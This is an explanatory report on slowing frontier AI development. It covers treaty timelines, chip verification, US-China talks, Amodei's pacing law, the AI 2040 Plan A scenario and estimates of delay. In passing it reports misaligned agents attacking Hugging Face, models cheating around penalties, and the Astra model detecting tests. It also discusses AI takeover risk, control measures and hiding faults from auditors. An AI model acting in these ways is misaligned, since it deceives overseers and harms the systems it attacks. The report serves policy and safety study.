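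A treaty proposed in January 2027 would be operating by August 2029 at the Montreal Protocol's pace, by July 2033 at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's and by early 2040 at the Chemical Weapons Convention's. The AI Futures Project's central forecast for superintelligence is July 2034, so a treaty that took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have only slightly better than an even chance of being ready in time, and that assumes it is proposed immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates for AGI are much later, and if they are right, even the Chemical Weapons Convention's pace would probably be fast enough.

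### What made the fast cases fast

The final talks on the Partial Test Ban Treaty began in Moscow on 15 July 1963. American, British and Soviet negotiators initialled the text ten days later, and the treaty was in force by 10 October. They could move this quickly because diplomats had been meeting in Geneva since 1958, and the United States and Britain had proposed a draft partial ban in 1962. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both sides. Only three governments had to agree, and they went ahead although France and China would not sign.

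The negotiators also left out underground tests, the hardest part of a full ban. Each side wanted to be sure it could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the United States insisted on inspections on Soviet soil. It reduced its demand to seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union offered at most three. The 1963 treaty therefore banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Governments did not sign a ban on all tests until 1996, and it is still not in force.

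The bank rescue shows how quickly a legislature can act when the damage is already visible. Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent Congress a three-page proposal five days later. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September, share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version on 3 October. Treasury officials had already sketched possible rescues in an April memo titled "Break the Glass". They also drafted the law broadly, which let the Treasury switch within weeks to buying shares in banks, although Congress had thought the money was mainly for buying bad mortgage assets.

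That flexibility sped up the rescue, but it gave one official wide discretion over $700 billion. An emergency AI law written the same way could let one official decide which company may keep working towards superintelligence, which would add to the risk of concentrated power.

China's rules on generative AI took four months because a regulator could issue them under its existing legal powers, without new legislation. The rules cover services offered to the Chinese public, so the regulator also didn't need to inspect anyone abroad. American agencies can also issue rules under existing powers. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres outside China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

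The United States has acted quickly but lightly on frontier models. By June 2026 President Trump had issued an executive order on AI that Amodei described as an incremental move towards a greater role for government. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, about ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Trump and six technology companies could agree so quickly because the accord is voluntary. It commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors, but breaking those commitments is not illegal.

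A crisis helped in most of these cases, including the Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted just over two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Relying on a crisis is riskier for superintelligence, because the first serious one might be irreversible. The Hugging Face attack was about the best warning a government could hope for, because it got politicians' attention and was mild enough to recover from. So far it has led to talks and promises faster than to binding rules.

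### What it would take to verify an AI agreement

Governments that agreed to hold back superintelligence would need to verify the agreement, which means checking that the other parties are keeping it.

1. How many advanced chips each country has, and where they are.
2. Whether the data centres match what their owners have declared.
3. What the chips are doing.

Chip accounting could begin with the main manufacturer in Taiwan. Each chip would go into a register, its owner would report every move, and inspectors would visit random sites to confirm that the listed chips were there. The register would be most likely to miss smuggled chips and chips sold before it began. If a country had five million advanced chips and its register missed 5% of them, 250,000 would be unregistered. That could be enough for a secret project, since it is about ten times as many chips as outside analysts think OpenAI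 used to train GPT-4, and newer chips are much faster.

Inspecting large data centres is the method closest to ordinary arms control. The centres are hard to hide because satellites can photograph their power lines and cooling equipment, and inspectors can count what is inside. Inspections could start within months if governments agreed to them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, in December 1987, and inspectors began work in July 1988. Equipment that both sides trust takes longer. An American X-ray machine for checking missile canisters at a Soviet factory did not start working until 1990.

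Checking what the chips are doing is the hardest task, because the chips that answer customers' questions can also train a new model. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the numbers that make up the model. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check whether it produced those fingerprints. A developer that left out a secret run would still have to account for the time its chips spent on it.

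Shavit's method would not be enough to verify a limit on recursive self-improvement, because an AI agent inventing a better training method uses chips in much the same way as one building a website. Inspectors would have to look at the work itself, and companies and armed forces would object to showing it to a rival. Negotiators would be tempted to leave this part out so they could sign quickly, as they did with underground nuclear tests in 1963. A treaty that covered only giant training runs would still slow some routes to superintelligence, but developers could shift their effort to the routes it missed.

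In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six approaches to verification. One builds security features into AI chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The approaches are largely independent, so a country that evaded one could still be caught by another. The researchers think a system built on these approaches could eventually work, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined attacker.

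Some of the lead time depends on how fast new chips replace old ones. Suppose engineers need two years to design and manufacture chips with built-in security features, and the world's stock of compute doubles every year. Two years after the secure chips go on sale, they would supply three-quarters of all compute. The old chips would supply the other quarter, which equals all the compute that existed when sales began. Four years after the work started, governments would still need another way to monitor the old chips, such as attached devices or regular visits.

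The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its first members two years to conclude inspection agreements, even though the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed a new body, which took four years to prepare. A reasonable guess is that governments could count chips and visit large data centres within a year of a serious agreement. Checking workloads well enough to satisfy a suspicious rival might take three to five years. Engineers can do much of the technical work before an agreement is signed, and *Pacing the Frontier* asks governments to support that work.

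### Where governments stand in December 2026

The EU has the strongest powers already in force. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model in the EU or withdraw it from sale there. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. These powers could delay the release of a dangerous product in Europe, but they would do little to stop an American or Chinese company from training a more capable system and using it only in its own laboratories.

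The United States has no federal law that limits how capable a frontier model may become. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a transparency bill in early 2026, according to Amodei. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, is before Congress. Bills that have not passed lapse when the congressional term ends on 3 January, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it. Amodei published principles for a different law in November.

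Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes her as saying this "can't wait until 2027". It almost certainly will have to, because Trump has promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. On the latest count, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. Unless they get those votes or Trump changes his mind, a binding federal limit is unlikely before his term ends in January 2029.

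Talks between the United States and China have moved quickly by diplomatic standards but have produced little detail. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, in which the White House promised the next exchange "by November" and China's State Council "in November".

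The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, which was working by the end of August. Setting up a line is easier than agreeing when to use it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-assisted hack or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 expected the November talks to cover similar unresolved questions: how to grade risks, which incidents a government must report and how soon, and what should happen if it fails to report one.

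After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This goes further than the understanding Joe Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the new agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how anyone would monitor it. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to always remain under human control, which is broader and vaguer. The new agreement concerns the use of AI in war and would not delay superintelligence.

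The two sides set the second round of the formal dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Whether the meeting took place is unconfirmed. In a Caixin column on 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods would help prepare for a later treaty, because each side would learn what the other considers dangerous.

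The two governments have recognised a problem, but neither has proposed a treaty to delay superintelligence, so the period measured in the table's last column has not started. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research group, thinks they have room for more discussion, partly because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead. But Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

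## What would the extra time be used for, and how much is enough?

A government that asks companies and rival states to wait has to explain what the extra time is for. The 2023 call for a six-month pause was weak on this point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei recalls that the question was always what anyone would do with the time. He still thinks slowing down "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he thinks current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

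This argument works well for experiments but less well for institutions. Suppose developers had paused for six months in 2023 and then resumed at their old speed, so that every later model appeared six months later. Safety researchers would have had no extra time to study each model before its successor arrived. But legislators would have had six more months before anyone built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and so would engineers working on ways to monitor chips. A delay when models are close to dangerous helps all three groups.

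The same argument could be used against slowing down in 2026, since researchers will probably learn more from the models of 2028 than from today's. Amodei doesn't want to wait because he worries that within six to 12 months, agents as misaligned as the ones in July could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

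### What Amodei would do with a year or two

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists four kinds of work that Amodei thinks need more time.

- "Operational excellence" includes avoiding mistakes such as the leaky test environments behind the Hugging Face attack.
- Alignment research still has to solve problems such as models that respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly.
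- Interpretability is the science of understanding what happens inside a model.
- Testing and evaluation look for dangerous abilities and behaviour before a company relies on a model.

Some of this work is much closer to being finished than the rest. A company might fix a leaky test environment in weeks, but Amodei has estimated that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what happens in a model. If they doubled that share every year, they would understand about 12% after two years and 48% after four. A delay of a year or two would therefore be enough only if partial understanding were enough, for instance if researchers learned to recognise deception before they understood everything else.

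Amodei proposes to gain the time in three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators have desks, badges, company laptops and most of the permissions of the company's own risk assessors. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to judge the alignment of the training process as well as the finished model.
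2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to slow down together could break competition law, so they would need an antitrust waiver, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* explains.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with China. These could begin with a ban on AI help for biological weapons, followed by required testing before release, then a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The last and least likely would be a full pause.

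The first step, embedding evaluators in AI companies, has a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, the blogger Brittney Ball (2026) takes this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Amodei reported in November that the work had begun. Embedded evaluators would not themselves add any time, but they would let others check a promise to slow down and could record how the company used the time.

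The second and third steps could add time, but the speed limit would be hard to enforce. Amodei models it on SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped numbers of missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles but cannot show what a data centre's chips are working on. Embedded evaluators could find out, though China and the United States would each have to trust the evaluators in the other's companies.

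Amodei's dates are also hard to reconcile. He argues that restricting chip exports and preventing the theft of models would widen the American lead over the next three to five years, making it easier to negotiate limits with China later. But he fears a serious attack within a year, and hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable. Unless the companies' own slowdown lasted much longer than that, an agreement reached after three to five years would probably come too late.

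Amodei believes that companies "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if they used an extra year or two to advance alignment. "Greatly" could mean a fall from 20% to 10%, or from 20% to 0.1%. In his November essay, he adds that developers and governments can make the risk very small with the right choices. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

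In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence theory of alignment" and says Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risk much worse, and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But he considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a year spent improving that practice would make the next few models safer but would not make superintelligence safe.

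### Plan A and its ten years

The most detailed case for a longer delay is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. It describes what its six authors think governments should do. They don't expect governments to do it, but they intend the consequences they describe as predictions. Without intervention, AI research in the scenario becomes fully automated and superintelligence arrives in 2030. Intervention delays superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that the final stretch of development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*).

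The dates below come mainly from ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, with details from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario.

1. In 2029 the United States and China make a deal. Companies stop developing new models, but customers can keep using existing ones. The two governments locate each other's advanced chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect.
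2. By 2030 most other countries have joined. Development resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise by the same amount at the same time. Companies publish their AI research, and dozens of them catch up with the leaders.
3. Between 2030 and 2035 capability rises to about the level of the best human experts. AI spreads through the economy, which grows very fast despite the ceiling.
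4. From 2035 to 2039 the ceiling stays where it is while researchers work out how to train honest AI systems and check that they have succeeded.
5. In 2040, once people are confident in the results, governments lift the limit and developers go on to superintelligence.

The fourth stage takes up almost half of the time gained. At first nobody has to trust the systems, because guards and other AI systems watch them, and the data centres' connections are too slow to copy a model out. Researchers also deliberately build some misaligned models and observe what they do. These controls would not contain a superintelligence, so the ceiling has to stay in place. Once the expert-level systems are honest enough, researchers use them to do most of the alignment work.

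Countries would also have to decide what values the systems should have and when they should obey a government. In the scenario, people give fully aligned AI the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while elected leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Many people would object to that even if the alignment methods worked. A longer delay would give them time to argue about it. Amodei also lists public deliberation as a benefit of pacing.

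The ten-year figure is partly a guess about how long an agreement could last. Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons not to plan on a much longer one. Arms control agreements tend to break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did within about two years. China or the United States might hide perhaps 1.5% of its chips, and by the plan's estimate, a secret project using them would need somewhat more than a decade to become decisively dangerous. And as chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous model might eventually need so little hardware that inspectors could not find it. A 30-year deal would therefore be risky even if alignment takes 30 years.

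The wait could extend past 2040. Larsen explains in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) that development resumes in January 2030 because governments in the scenario have quickly become confident that they can prevent the theft of models. If they weren't confident, they could remain paused. The final pause can also continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, according to an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Astral Codex Ten would accept a wait until 2100 if aligned AI systems advised it, because by then those systems could prevent the deal from collapsing.

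### What Plan A assumes, and how much risk remains

Plan A depends on several assumptions, and failure of any one of them could make the decade shorter or less useful.

- American leaders come to believe in the danger while there is still time to act.
- China agrees to the deal, perhaps because it fears the same dangers and is behind in the race, so that an enforced tie would suit it.
- Inspectors can find almost all the chips, and monitoring equipment is ready in a year or two.
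- Expert-level AI is capable enough to help solve alignment but still weak enough to contain.

The first assumption is the most doubtful. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. The people who wrote Plan A give it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20% chance of happening. The fourth assumption matters most for how long the delay should be, because whether the years at the ceiling produce a solution depends on it. If expert-level systems were good at programming but poor at judging arguments about alignment, as METR's November results suggest current models are, researchers might spend the whole period generating work that nobody could rely on.

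According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), members of the team put the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction at 10 to 30%. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if Plan A goes ahead. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but considers every alternative worse. The two figures don't show how much Plan A would reduce the risk, because total catastrophe can include outcomes other than extinction. A better comparison for the 15% is Kokotajlo's view that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people.

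In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated the chance of an AI takeover under five levels of political and company support for safety. His estimates ranged from 7% under Plan A, the most cautious, to 75% under Plan E, where almost nobody makes an effort on safety. These estimates don't show how much of the benefit comes from extra time, because the more cautious plans also involve more money, staff and government support.

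*AI 2040* also describes less ambitious alternatives. In Plan C, a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months and spends most of that lead on safety. The project's "Alignment Roadmap" sets out what the company should do, and *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises it in four phases.

1. The company prepares until AI triples the speed of its research staff.
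2. It uses AI to speed up safety work, while guarding against systems that secretly work against it.
3. It pauses when its AI can do both AI research and safety research, and uses the pause to make that AI trustworthy.
4. It hands the management of further development to the AI.

The company would pause late because more capable AI does more safety research per month and is more informative to study. This is the reasoning behind Amodei's comparison with bacteria, applied to a later stage. But the roadmap, which its authors call a very rough draft, acknowledges that misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's scenario, an *AI 2040* author explains that Plan A allows many more years in which many people can study roughly human-level AI.

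Real companies may not use even the time that Plan C assumes. Qubit reports that Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100 people, roughly 40% of them employees of leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its research. He also asked how much of that lead the company would give up for safety. The typical answers were about three months and a third of the lead, which means about one month for safety. This was a show of hands, not a careful survey, but many people in the room knew how these companies behave.

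### Why the estimates differ so much

Other estimates fall both within and outside that range. A comment on *The Checklist*, an essay about what success in AI safety would involve, suggests a delay of perhaps at least five years before anyone builds "wildly superhuman AI". *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* argues that some of the necessary research may take decades. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog says a definitive solution could easily take many years, but expects that developers can "muddle through" without one and still make a good outcome likely.

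People who expect a short delay to be enough usually think developers can keep finding faults, fixing them and checking the next model, as they do now. Kokotajlo doubts that this will keep working, because a capable misaligned system might hide its faults until it was too late to fix them. He also expects developers to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes to repeat a training run with a different design. Six stops of four months each would take two years, not counting any repeated runs.

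Extra staff cannot always shorten the work. If each experiment takes four months and its design depends on the result of the last, ten experiments take more than three years however many people the laboratory employs. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* similarly argues that some theoretical problems seem to need one person to think deeply and connect many ideas, which in the past has often taken decades. A large research programme could finish quickly if alignment is mainly a matter of testing many independent fixes, but not if it needs a new theory. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone, and his hope of finishing within Plan A depends on help from AI.

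People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and this affects the answer more than it might seem to. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at *R*₀ and halves every *H* years of extra safety work. The delay needed to reach an acceptable risk *R* is

*T* = *H* × log₂(*R*₀ / *R*)

If the risk starts at 20%, the middle of the Plan A team's range for extinction, the formula gives these delays.

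| Time for the risk to halve | To reach 10% | To reach 1% | To reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 2.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | 4.3 years | 7.6 years |
| 3 years | 3 years | 13 years | 23 years |

Two people who both think the risk halves every year can disagree by more than six years about how long to delay, because one would accept a 10% risk and the other only 0.1%. If they also disagree about how hard alignment is, their answers can range from six months to 23 years. Someone who would accept 10% may be thinking of what a company can do while its rivals race. Few people would accept a 10% risk for a bridge or an airliner, and the risk from superintelligence also falls on everyone who never agreed to take part.

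Amodei and Kokotajlo seem to disagree by a factor of at least two about how quickly extra time makes AI safer. If Amodei's "greatly" means at least a halving of the risk within a year or two, *H* in the formula is at most two years. Kokotajlo's figures imply that the risk falls from somewhere above 50% to 15% over ten years, which means it halves about every six years if it starts at 50% and about every four if it starts at 90%. This comparison is rough, because Plan A also changes much besides the date and Kokotajlo's 15% may include catastrophes other than AI turning on people.

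### Whether time is useful by itself

Nobody has shown that risk falls steadily with time. Risk could stay level for years and then drop after a discovery, or researchers could learn that a method they had trusted doesn't work. Companies could also use the time to improve their products, hire, and prepare to race once the delay ends.

The extra time OpenAI took with Astra in 2026 was useful but not enough. Rodriguez describes how the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. Outside testers found that Astra often detected that it was being tested. They told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A longer pause might have produced better tests, but it would not have changed the decision unless OpenAI had agreed beforehand to act on the results. OpenAI had instead written in its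 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

This favours ending a delay when safety work meets a stated condition. Larsen lists one such proposal, Plan S, among the serious competitors to Plan A. It would halt frontier AI progress for at least a few years and let it resume when, for example, alignment research had advanced far enough or researchers had a reliable lie detector for AI. A fixed date is easier to put in a treaty and helps researchers plan, but whoever chooses it has to guess how fast the research will progress.

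Researchers could replace part of the guess about how much time is enough with measurements. For example, they could plant faults, such as hidden goals, in a set of models and ask auditors who don't know what was planted to find them. If auditors repeated the exercise every year on models of the same capability, the change in the share of faults they missed would show how fast detection was improving. They would also need to repeat it on more capable models to see how much harder detection gets.

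Suppose auditors now miss 60% of the faults, and a year of research halves that share for any given model, but each new generation of models raises it by half. With two new generations a year, the share missed would rise to about 68%, but if companies slowed to one, it would fall to 45%. These numbers are invented, but companies could collect real ones without waiting for a treaty. Those measurements could also show whether slowing down further would be worthwhile.

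Another useful test would be whether safety methods carry over from one generation of models to the next. Researchers could write down which methods they expect to work on the next model. If most of those methods worked, Amodei's estimate of a year or two would look more plausible. If each generation needed new methods, a decade would look more realistic. Embedded evaluators could keep these records. They could also compare what safety teams had found by a training run's original start date with what they found during a delay, such as Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next run.

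These tests would miss some of the danger. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during it. The risk that auditors can measure could therefore fall quickly with little change in the risk of hidden failures, which worries Kokotajlo most.

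## How much time would the proposed measures buy?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the measures American companies and legislators could adopt alone would buy between a few days and about a year. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, and Plan A aims for ten years. A treaty could buy more time, but only as long as governments kept to it.

Until late 2026, few supporters of pacing had estimated how much time it would buy. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack measures nobody proposed and supporters claim benefits that might never arrive. The main proposals are waiting periods, postponed training runs, caps on compute for AI research, capability thresholds and a treaty on training runs.

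### What Amodei and Anthropic offered

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline for an American law with five principles.

1. Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test and audit frontier models.
3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
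5. Developers must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises the principle.

The first three would mainly produce information, although Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training, internal use or release when the risk is unacceptable. The last two are meant to slow development directly.

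The speed limit has to separate dangerous uses of AI in AI research from routine ones. For years, companies have used models to filter training data and run calculations more efficiently on their chips. A waiting period would let companies continue that work with older models, so legislators would not have to ban AI assistance altogether, but they would still have to define which research improves a model's capabilities.

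Anthropic also took two steps without waiting for a law. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, by six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said Anthropic would use the extra weeks mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

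Outsiders cannot easily check either promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company also decides which research counts as safety work, exempt from the 14-day rule. But the blogger believes that something was delayed, because Anthropic reported a delay of more than a month to investors in a filing on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

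### How a waiting period adds time

During a waiting period the company keeps working, but at the speed its previous model allows. Let *L* be the length of the wait, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the speed of research with the old model and the new one. If the company needs longer than *L* to develop the next generation, that generation arrives late by

*L* × (1 − *s*₁ / *s*₂)

Suppose the waiting period is 60 days. If the new model makes research twice as fast as the old one did, the next generation arrives 30 days late. If it makes research only 20% faster, the delay is 10 days. The delay from a waiting period is therefore small while AI contributes little to AI research, and it grows as AI contributes more.

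The delays add up over several generations. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) estimated the total delay from Anthropic's own rule. Assuming six generations of Claude before Anthropic loses control, he multiplied six by 14 days and got 84 days. He called this optimistic because it assumes no progress during each wait. If each model doubled the speed of research and the company kept working with the previous one during the wait, the total would be 42 days.

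The formula no longer applies once a company can build a new model in less time than the waiting period. With a 90-day wait and a new model every 30 days, researchers would have to work with a model three generations behind the newest. The rule would then slow progress much more, at the stage when regulators would otherwise have the least time.

The AI Futures Project used its own, more detailed model of AI progress to estimate the delay to two milestones: AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland gives these median results.

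| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by roughly its own length, and the later milestone by nearly twice that. It would probably delay superintelligence by more, because developers would go through further generations of models before reaching it.

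These estimates are more likely to be too high than too low for the law Amodei proposes. They assume the waiting period starts in January 2027, and Congress will not have passed such a law by then. A later start would slow fewer generations of models. The modelling also applies the wait to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

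The results are also medians from wide distributions, so under the model there is an even chance that the true delay would be shorter. They depend heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody has measured well. Lifland considers 60 to 90 days a good first step but recommends a longer wait. In *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had suggested nine months.

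### Why a six-week postponement adds two or three days

Lifland's team estimates that Anthropic's postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The team thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic postponed the run without stopping its research. During the six weeks, its staff can still test new algorithms, train existing models further and use those models to write code. Some of the chips intended for the run can do other work. The delayed run can also use methods that were not ready in November, so the resulting model may be better than one trained on the original date.

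Anthropic loses six weeks of whatever extra research speed the new model would have provided. In the formula for waiting periods, losing two to three days out of 42 would mean that the new model made research about 5 to 8% faster than the alternatives available at the time. This simplifies the AI Futures Project's model, but it shows how a long postponement can cause only a short delay.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing how much the postponement would hurt Anthropic's competitive position, which may be a lot even if superintelligence arrives only days later. The postponement may also be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models much harder to steal, since delaying superintelligence by two or three days would barely affect the risk of theft.

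The 14-day waiting period delays AI more than the six-week postponement if Anthropic keeps the waiting period in place, because the company would apply it to every new frontier model.

### Capping the compute used for research

A cap on research compute starts slowing progress immediately, even if AI does not yet help researchers much, because researchers have fewer chips for experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors check the disclosures, and that the law limit the share used to make models more capable.

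In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. After the change, capabilities research gets 19%, serving customers gets 51%, and safety work also gets more. They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. That is several times as long as the delay from a 60-to-90-day wait, but they think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put a longer-lasting policy in place.

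Cutting research from 64% of compute to 15% leaves researchers with less than a quarter of the chips they had. They would drop the least useful experiments first, so progress would probably slow by less than three-quarters. The cap would also weaken as companies bought more chips. If a company's total compute doubled every year, 15% of the total would equal the amount it originally used for research after about 25 months. Regulators could prevent this by lowering the percentage over time or by limiting the absolute amount of compute.

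Auditors would need detailed records. The longer web version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), asks companies to log the chips, user, model and data behind every job. It concedes that basic logging would not be robust enough if companies tried hard to evade the cap, but argues that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the law allowed.

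Auditors would also have to decide which research makes models more capable. Work that makes a model easier to monitor might also make it more useful. To get around this problem, Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies would also publish the code and results from their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company would then have little reason to pass off valuable capabilities work as safety research, because its competitors could read it.

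elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer a compute cap to a waiting period but would ideally use both, because the cap slows research straight away and the waiting period has more effect later. They were responding to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who would rather restrict the use of new models inside companies. They consider the two options close enough that campaigners should push for whichever is more feasible.

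### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's outline, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, whose levels it has not yet specified. This would delay developers only if they reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. For example, if they reached the first threshold in June 2027 and the safeguards were ready the following March, the delay would be nine months.

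OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to everything that could come next. If it gave the *N* tokens that actually appeared the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

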